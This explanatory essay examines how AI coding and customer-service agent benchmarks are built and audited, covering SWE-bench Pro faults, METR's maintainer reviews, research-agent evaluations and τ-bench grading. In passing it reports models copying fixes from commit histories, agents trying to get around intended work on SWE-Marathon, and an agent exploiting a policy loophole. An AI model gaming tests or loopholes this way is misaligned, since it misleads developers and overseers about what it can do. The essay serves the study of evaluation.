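OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The benchmark is meant to fix the known faults of its predecessors while still taking tasks and tests from real projects.

To limit contamination, SWE-bench Pro draws on public projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to release it on the same terms. This was expected to deter companies from training commercial models on the code. The benchmark also uses 18 private repositories bought from startups. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones, and 276 come from the startups. The licences do not hide the code, but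 they may have helped. When OpenAI ran its contamination test on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changes to only one or two lines. Pro excludes tasks that require changes to ten lines or fewer, and its average fix changes 107 lines in four files.

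To make the tests fair, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of functions the tests use. One task asks the agent to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing book details from Google Books. The requirements specify the new function's name, `stage_from_google_books`, which is the kind of information pylint-4551 lacks. People also reviewed the fail-to-pass tests and removed any that were irrelevant or too broad.

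Deng and colleagues removed these additions to measure their effect. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests rejecting valid solutions, but some of it may have occurred because a list of requirements also helps an agent work out what to build. Either way, roughly two-thirds of the successes depended on text written by hand for the benchmark.

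### The audit of Pro

In February, OpenAI checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination but reported no audit of the benchmark's tests; that audit followed in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

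In the first review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish missing information from information a developer could work out from the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before looking at the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

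The reviewers found four types of fault:

- Tests that are too strict, like those of pylint-4551.
- Descriptions that leave out something the tests require and that an agent could not reasonably infer, like that of sympy-18199.
- Tests that are too weak, so that an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions, which point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions an Open Library task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

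OpenAI's estimate of 30% is a share of the whole public set, which makes it more informative than the 59.4% for Verified. It could still be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. A table in R&D World (2026) shows its GPT-5.5 scoring 58.6% on Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scoring 80.3%. But The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

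### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of the tasks are broken

Models can pass some broken tasks. Otherwise, no model could have scored 80.3%, and Mythos 5 could not have reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified.

| | Verified | Pro, agent-assisted review | Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if none of these could be passed | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
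| Score of Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Faulty tasks it must have passed, at least | 59 | 56 | 105 |

The last row follows from subtraction. A score of 80.3% means that the model failed 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 were among the 249 that the engineers judged broken, the model still passed the other 105.

Weak tests partly explain how the model passed broken tasks, because they make a task easier to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, weak tests were the fault the engineers chose most often. The model therefore also passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed what the tests required. The test file for pylint-4551, for instance, also uses a function called `get_visibility`, so a good model might guess the name `get_annotation` from the pattern. The model may also have memorized the human fix or found it in the project's history. "Broken"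 in these audits means that a task is an unfair measure, and a model can still pass such a task by luck or for the wrong reason.

The score is therefore very hard to interpret. The engineers count 482 tasks without known faults, and given the published total, the model could have solved anywhere from 70% to 100% of them. The figure is 70% if the model passed every broken task, and rises to 100% if it passed only 105 of the broken ones.

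The speed of progress is also uncertain. OpenAI writes that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The lower figure matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. GPT-5 scored 41.8% at high effort without that limit, so a good part of the apparent gain came from letting the agent spend more.

The agent harness also affects scores. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the benchmark in two harnesses. The model scored 50.5% in a plain command-line harness and 54.7% in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The smallest version's scores in the two harnesses differed by almost 15 points.

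### Writing tasks for the purpose and checking them with models

Based on the audits, OpenAI argues that experienced developers should write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, and that models have made faults much easier to find.

SWE-bench Pro is good evidence for the first lesson. People rewrote the descriptions, built the environments and removed bad tests, yet about 30% of the tasks were still broken. They were fitting descriptions to tests already written for another purpose. Someone who writes the instruction and the tests together can decide from the start which differences between solutions should count. If the tasks also stay private, models cannot learn the answers in training. OpenAI cites GDPval, its benchmark of tasks written by professionals, as an example.

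But purpose-written tests can have the same faults. The refund shop had its own purpose-written grader, and an agent could still refund the mugs. Real projects also supply bugs that real users ran into, in code of realistic size and untidiness, and this advantage is easy to lose. Careful work also limits the number of tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20, all of them very long. Reviewers attacked its tests and environments in search of shortcuts, and it has several layers of added checks, but agents still tried to get around the intended work in 13.8% of runs. Each task is worth five percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

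The second lesson also holds up, though OpenAI published no costs. Having five engineers review each of the 731 public tasks would have required 3,655 reviews, and the filter reduced this to 1,430. Where the agent-assisted review named a type of fault, the engineers' labels overlapped with it in 74% of cases. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task.

The agents were worst at noticing weak tests, which they named as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. This gap is serious because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass, and developers have little reason to investigate a task that their agent has passed. Models are therefore useful for narrowing down what people have to read, but a model's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that a test is sound. OpenAI could have estimated how much the filter misses by having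 engineers review a random sample of the tasks it did not flag.

Both lessons concern work that is easiest to do before a benchmark is published. SWE-bench Verified had been in use for 18 months when OpenAI stopped using it, and SWE-bench Pro for about ten months when OpenAI advised against it. By then, companies had announced many models with scores on both.

### Which coding benchmarks the laboratories report now

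Anthropic was still reporting scores on both benchmarks in June 2026. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI were using FrontierCode 2.0, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives these results from Anthropic's launch:

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
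| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

On FrontierCode, Fable ran at its second-highest effort setting and Carbon at medium, so the comparison is not quite even. More effort doesn't always raise the score, though. Fable scored lower at its highest setting than at its second-highest, and the highest setting cost an average of $44.70 per task, compared with $6.72 at the third-highest.

OpenAI's choice of benchmarks overlaps with Anthropic's. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line benchmark, among the main results. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), which covers the November release, reports that the cheaper model, Sol, came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost.

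The SWE-bench website still offers a ranking on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every model runs in the same simple harness, so differences between harnesses cannot affect the order. The research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). The SWE-bench team has meanwhile moved on to different kinds of test, such as ProgramBench, released in May 2026, in which models have to write whole programs from scratch.

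The same model can score very differently on a newer benchmark. In June, Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, solved about 80% of the tasks in Pro. It scored 29.3% on the first version of FrontierCode, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. FrontierCode has different tasks and a higher standard, so the gap has more than one cause. FrontierCode 2.0 grades whether a patch is good enough for a real project to merge, and code can pass every test without meeting that standard. Jimenez and colleagues warned of this in 2023, when they found that models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's.

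## Agents' finished work reviewed by the people who would use it

Before a software project accepts a patch, a maintainer reads it and may reject it even if it passes every test. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this would happen to agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, even after a correction for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

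### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open, so the maintainers could review it on GitHub much as they normally would. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to something they would merge.

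METR made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though real projects usually expect contributors to include tests. Maintainers saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also mixed in 47 human patches, the original fixes for about half of the issues, chosen at random. The projects had already merged all 47, so perfectly consistent reviewers would have accepted every one, but the maintainers accepted 68%.

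METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. A model whose work was as acceptable as the human fixes would score 100%. The test scores need no correction because every human fix passes the tests.

This correction is sensible but rough. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human fixes could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, so a raw 34% could mean a corrected rate of 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, a raw 34% would mean that only 41% of the patches were good.

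The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about finishing touches. When METR repeated its analysis with this 80% mark as the standard for success, the agents' scores were still about half as high as their test scores.

### What the maintainers accepted and rejected

The maintainers' corrected acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR also compared how fast the two scores rose from older to newer models. A positive number in the table's last column means that the test score rose faster. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, and a result less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

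| | Test score minus maintainers' score (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, corrected | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, corrected | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, corrected | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
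| pytest, corrected | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every row shows a gap between the two scores, but the difference in their yearly gains is less consistent. When METR leaves out GPT-5, that difference shrinks from 9.6 to 4.1 points a year, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' score rose faster than the test score. METR treats the trend as suggestive at most, which seems right.

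METR also expressed the gap as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. These figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks. Still, predictions based on the tests alone would have greatly overestimated how much work an agent could take over.

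Some of the rejected patches were false passes, because they did not fix the reported problem or they broke other code. Others did what the issue required but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to measure style, but a maintainer who has to rewrite the code still saves less time than one would expect from the score.

The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 improved mainly by passing tests that earlier models would have failed, with work that fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models of its time.

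METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, while the human patches were final versions that had already been through a real review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes.

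The models are also old by now, and METR's figures cannot tell us how many of a current model's patches a maintainer would merge.

METR had compared test results with human review once before, using 18 tasks, one model and its own researchers as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, versus about 17 in the new study, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

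### Whether the tests also reject good patches

In its main analysis, METR treats every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. This is fair only if good patches rarely fail the tests. To check, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for one issue (3.7%). OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark and found that 75 (54%) had tests that were too strict or too broad.

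Most of this difference comes from how the two groups chose their tasks. OpenAI looked only at tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, where unfair tests are more common. METR's 27 issues came from a pilot and a later check. They were not a random sample, but METR did not select them for difficulty.

OpenAI's 75 tasks make up 15% of the benchmark's 500. If they are the only ones with unfair tests, a random draw of 27 tasks would contain about four of them on average, and one or none about 7% of the time. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, but METR's result is still somewhat low.

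The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged the particular patch an agent had submitted, which could be wrong even if the test was unfair. The maintainers also had to be willing to merge the patch. They turned down almost a third of the human fixes, so they probably turned down some correct patches among the 31 as well.

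Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, which lies between the two figures. METR's sample is too small to settle the matter, because it found one case in 27, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

The effect on METR's main result is limited. For an agent that passes 60% of the tasks, a false-fail rate of 3.7% among the remaining patches would add about 2 points to the maintainers' corrected score. A rate of 19% would add about 11 points, roughly halving the 24-point gap.

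### Two research papers graded by the original authors

Software comes with tests, but there may be no program that can check an agent's answer to an open research question, and an expert may need days to judge it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent worked without access to the papers. Each paper's lead author, who already knew the question well, then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were not public, the agent could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

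One question was whether changes to a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can split its personality into separate traits that people can measure and control. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate because new data differ from the old. The alarm has to work without the correct answers for the new data.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a harness called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, a budget for renting processors, its own computer and web access. It could also ask other AI systems to review its drafts. People intervened to fix a bug in the harness, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for a more readable final version.

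The agent did all the research engineering itself. It surveyed earlier work, fixed faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, most of whom had predicted it would get stuck on errors. The original authors found its initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

They rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 (reject) and the alarm paper 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6.

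David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personality paper and objected to the choice of traits, the measurements and the data. The agent had picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without giving a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so a model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary. The agent also used few training texts and gave little justification for them.

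Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the alarm paper and objected most strongly to its reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could help. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Nguyen also thought the alarm the agent proposed instead largely copied published methods. It beat two established methods on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5.

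Both reviewers also found the writing hard to follow, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

The logs show why the agent's papers were so weak. In the personality project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the alarm project, it gave up on all six of its approaches within the first 14 hours and spent the rest documenting why they had failed. It left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent on each project.

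An AI reviewer that saw only the finished drafts never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, including the one about hand-picked traits. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. That overlap with the human objections is mildly encouraging for using models as graders, but both papers were bad, so the AI reviewer may simply reject everything. It was also too lenient, usually giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts dismissed outright.

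### What two cases can show

Two rejections are poor evidence of how often agents fail at research, since an agent that succeeded 70% of the time would still fail both projects 9% of the time. The rejections are better evidence of how agents fail, because Kirgis and colleagues read the full logs and found the same faults in both projects. The researchers also repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset but spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again contributed nothing new.

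The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. In a comment not meant for the formal review, Africa said that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Reviewers who make that kind of comparison might underrate an agent that took a good but different approach. The reviewers are also among the study's authors. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence.

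The study also has no human baseline like METR's 47 patches. Reviewers might have rejected some good human papers under the same conditions. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Still, the agent's papers were far below the borderline, and their main faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed signals, do not depend on the reviewer's taste.

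Newer models do well at research when the problem is fixed and the result is scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight problems in AI research while a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so the type of task is only one possible reason for the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' results.

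*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Models with high benchmark scores can also fall short on ordinary office tasks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

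### Can a model predict the experts' verdict?

Expert review would cost much less if a model could reliably predict what the experts would conclude. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this on AI safety research proposals. A model is given two proposals and must predict which one an experienced researcher preferred.

Finding preferences that other researchers shared was the hard part. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal got independent scores from four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also reported how confident they were.

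Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other on 53% of the comparisons, barely more than chance. Overall agreement was no higher afterwards, at 49%, but it rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. In recordings of the discussions, the most common cause of disagreement was different expectations about what would work (23%), followed by different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count (21%). In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal.

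Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs. Based on the time set aside for scoring and discussion, the researchers spent about 90 hours, or roughly one hour per usable pair.

The 77% estimate of human accuracy comes from comparing these preferences with the scores of researchers who were not in the same discussion. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal scored higher. For 50 pairs of proposals, they could instead use a researcher who had scored both, and agreement was 83%. The human figure is therefore uncertain by several percentage points and applies only to cases that Baig and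 colleagues selected for being clear.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time at its highest effort setting. The other models scored from about 41% to just under 60%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

METR's correction would be misleading here because random guessing between two options already scores 50%, whereas an agent that submits nonsense to a maintainer should score close to zero. Dividing 60 by 77 gives 78%, which makes Fable 5 look fairly close to the experts. But Fable 5 is only 10 points above guessing, while the experts are 27 points above it, so the model has covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to expert performance.

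Models fell short partly because, when both proposals answered the same question, they often favoured the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on these pairs, but there were only 18 of them. On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy.

Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this benchmark, although both were among the leading models on general agent benchmarks. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so its scores are weak evidence of how the models rank against each other.

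A perfect score on TASTE would show only that a model agreed with the researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. The benchmark doesn't compare models' answers with the results of the proposed research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could sometimes be right and still be marked wrong.

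## τ-bench: simulated customers and checks on a database

Expert review costs too much to repeat after every change to an agent. τ-bench runs its tests without people. A language model plays the customer, and a program grades the agent by comparing the final contents of a database with the correct ones. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. The Greek letter tau stands for "tool-agent-user".

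### One booking from script to grade

The agent works for an invented online shop or airline. It receives a written policy on matters such as which tickets customers may change, and about a dozen tools for reading and changing the company's database. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a script that only the simulated customer sees.

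In one airline task, the customer wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Suppose the script asks for the cheapest economy flight after 11 a.m., with no insurance. The customer wants to pay with two travel vouchers, worth $250 and $100. If the airline accepts only one, the customer will use the larger voucher and put the rest on a credit card. The script also tells the customer not to volunteer details before the agent asks for them. The trial could then go like this:

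1. The evaluation harness loads a fresh copy of the database and starts the conversation. The customer writes that they need a flight to Seattle.
2. The agent asks for the customer's ID, the date and any preferences, then searches the flights. The cheapest suitable one costs $270.
3. The customer offers both vouchers. The policy allows one per booking, so the agent explains this and asks how to proceed.
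4. The customer chooses the $250 voucher and the card. The agent repeats the details, the customer confirms, and the agent calls the booking tool.
5. The customer ends the conversation, and the program grades the result.

The person who wrote the task has already recorded the correct action, a single booking with the right flight, passenger and payments. After the conversation, the program checks that the database is identical to the one this action would produce. An agent that uses the smaller voucher or adds insurance fails, and so does one that books correctly but also changes something else.

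Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a total price. For these, the program looks for the required text in the agent's messages, and the agent has to pass both this check and the database check (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

The conversation can go many ways, but the script should allow only one correct result. So the task writer has to decide what the customer would do about the vouchers before any agent takes the test.

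### What the method saves and what it misses

Simulated conversations are cheap. In *τ²-Bench*, the paper on τ-bench's successor, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer. A conversation cost about 15 cents, and one trial of all 279 tasks cost about $40. Nobody had to pose as a customer or read the trajectories, so a developer can afford to run every task several times. People still have to write the policies, scripts and correct actions.

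The database doesn't record how the agent treated the customer. An agent can be rude or ask for the same detail three times and still pass because the final reservation is correct. Cao and colleagues' corrupt successes passed in the same way. The grade is also pass or fail, so an agent that completes four of five requests scores the same as one that does nothing.

### Deriving pass@k and pass^k

Because trials cost little to run, it became practical to measure consistency, and τ-bench introduced pass^k to do so. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts succeed with probability pᵏ. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all its tasks, and its pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

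The agent's true success rate on a task, p, is unknown, so the evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Raising c/n to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. For example, if the agent solves a task half the time, the true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, the agent succeeds twice with probability 25%, once with probability 50% and never with probability 25%. The squared success rates are 100%, 25% and 0%, and their weighted average is 37.5%.

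The standard estimator avoids this error by considering every possible group of k runs among the n. Let C(n, k) be the number of such groups. C(c, k) of them contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimates for one task are therefore:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Any group of k runs contains only successes with probability pᵏ, so the share of groups with only successes equals pᵏ on average. With six successes in eight runs, the estimated pass^3 is C(6, 3) / C(8, 3) = 20/56, or about 36%. The estimated pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three runs therefore include a success. The evaluator repeats this for every task and averages the results.

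Two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has, as before, a pass^3 of about 42%. An agent that always solves half the tasks and has a 50% chance on each of the others also averages 75%, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.5³)/2, or about 56%. A company could use the second agent by sending the unreliable kinds of request to staff, but this wouldn't work with the first agent, which is equally likely to fail on any request.

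Real agents also do better on some tasks than on others. When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks per attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. With a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%. Much of its score must have come from tasks that it solved nearly every time.

### When the database check gives the wrong grade

In some airline tasks, as with the refund shop's ninety-day request, the agent should refuse, for example when a customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%), while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%.

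The empty agent looks even better on pass^k. It does the same thing in every trial, so its score stays at 38% as k grows, while GPT-4o's falls. Pass^k can't correct for a grader that makes the same mistake in every trial. Running an empty agent before publication would have exposed the fault with almost no effort.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem on a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. According to Anthropic, it used a loophole in the policy to find a better solution for the customer than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

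Such a loophole could arise if an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but lets anyone upgrade them, and allows changes to upgraded tickets. An agent that upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight has followed every rule, but the database no longer matches the expected result, which assumes the agent refused the change.

Whether such a grade is a false fail depends on what the airline wants. An airline that sells cheap tickets that customers can't change might consider the fail correct. Anthropic was judging its own model and looked at the result from the customer's side. The policy's owners have to decide whether the loophole is acceptable. If it is, the grader needs to accept a second final state as correct.

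### Mistakes by the simulated customer

An agent can also fail because the simulated customer departs from the script. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations for such errors. An error counted as critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for example because the customer asked for something that contradicted the goal.

| Tasks | Conversations | Any customer error | Critical error |
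|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

Critical errors by the simulated customer lower pass^k much more than the average score. If the customer ruins 13% of conversations at random, a perfect agent scores 87% per attempt but only about 57% on pass^4. A reader of the leaderboard would attribute the whole shortfall to an inconsistent agent. These error rates are for GPT-4.1 as the customer, and another model could make more or fewer errors.

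### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated customer can follow the script perfectly and still behave differently from a real one. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also tested 31 language models in the same role. The main comparison used GPT-5.2 as the agent and the same grader throughout.

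The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models simulating customers, reaching up to 77.8%. An agent that seems ready in simulation could therefore fail considerably more often with real customers.

The simulated customers were easier to serve in several ways. They tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas people often gave only part of what the agent needed. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of GPT-4o's contained polite wording, compared with 15% of people's. People also complained more openly when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured most of this by counting words and patterns, so the individual figures are rough. They did not establish which habit raised the agent's score.

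Better models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, combining behaviour, task results and survey answers. People scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. In a small trial on 50 tasks, instructions based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini resemble people in some respects but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

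The agent scored lower with customers played by four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than with customers played by people. These models also had trouble following the script, so the lower scores don't mean they were more realistic.

The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also said whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 71% of the conversations that the program graded as failures and 67% of those it graded as successes. The program's grade was therefore almost unrelated to whether participants thought the task was done.

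The grader may still have been right in some of those cases, because customers can't see the database. A customer who gets a refund against the policy will probably be satisfied, and one who is correctly refused may well say the task was not completed. However, some τ-bench tasks do have faulty answer keys. A company that wants to know whether customers are satisfied also has to ask them, since the database can't show this.

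### Which people the simulation resembles

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent scored 67.0% on the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two published scores could therefore differ by nine points solely because they used different simulated customers.

People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in 18 retail tasks. There were three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design.

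The overall rate for American participants seems close, at 45.2%, but it was 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The difference between dialects remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

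Agreement on the average also hid errors on particular tasks. People succeeded 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded 60% of the time, and 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers never did. Chance is a less likely explanation for the first gap than for the second. It probably explains part of the second, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

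In both studies, people acted out someone else's request and had no money at stake. Real customers may be more impatient, or may try harder. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an agent scoring 80% with simulated customers will give 80% of real customers what they need.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers use simulated customers to compare many agents, then have people play the customer in a smaller set of the tasks that covers every domain and a range of difficulty. If the agents rank differently with people, the simulation was a poor guide. This approach keeps most of the savings, and the refund shop could do it with its own staff and a few dozen tasks.

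### Grading the customer as well as the agent

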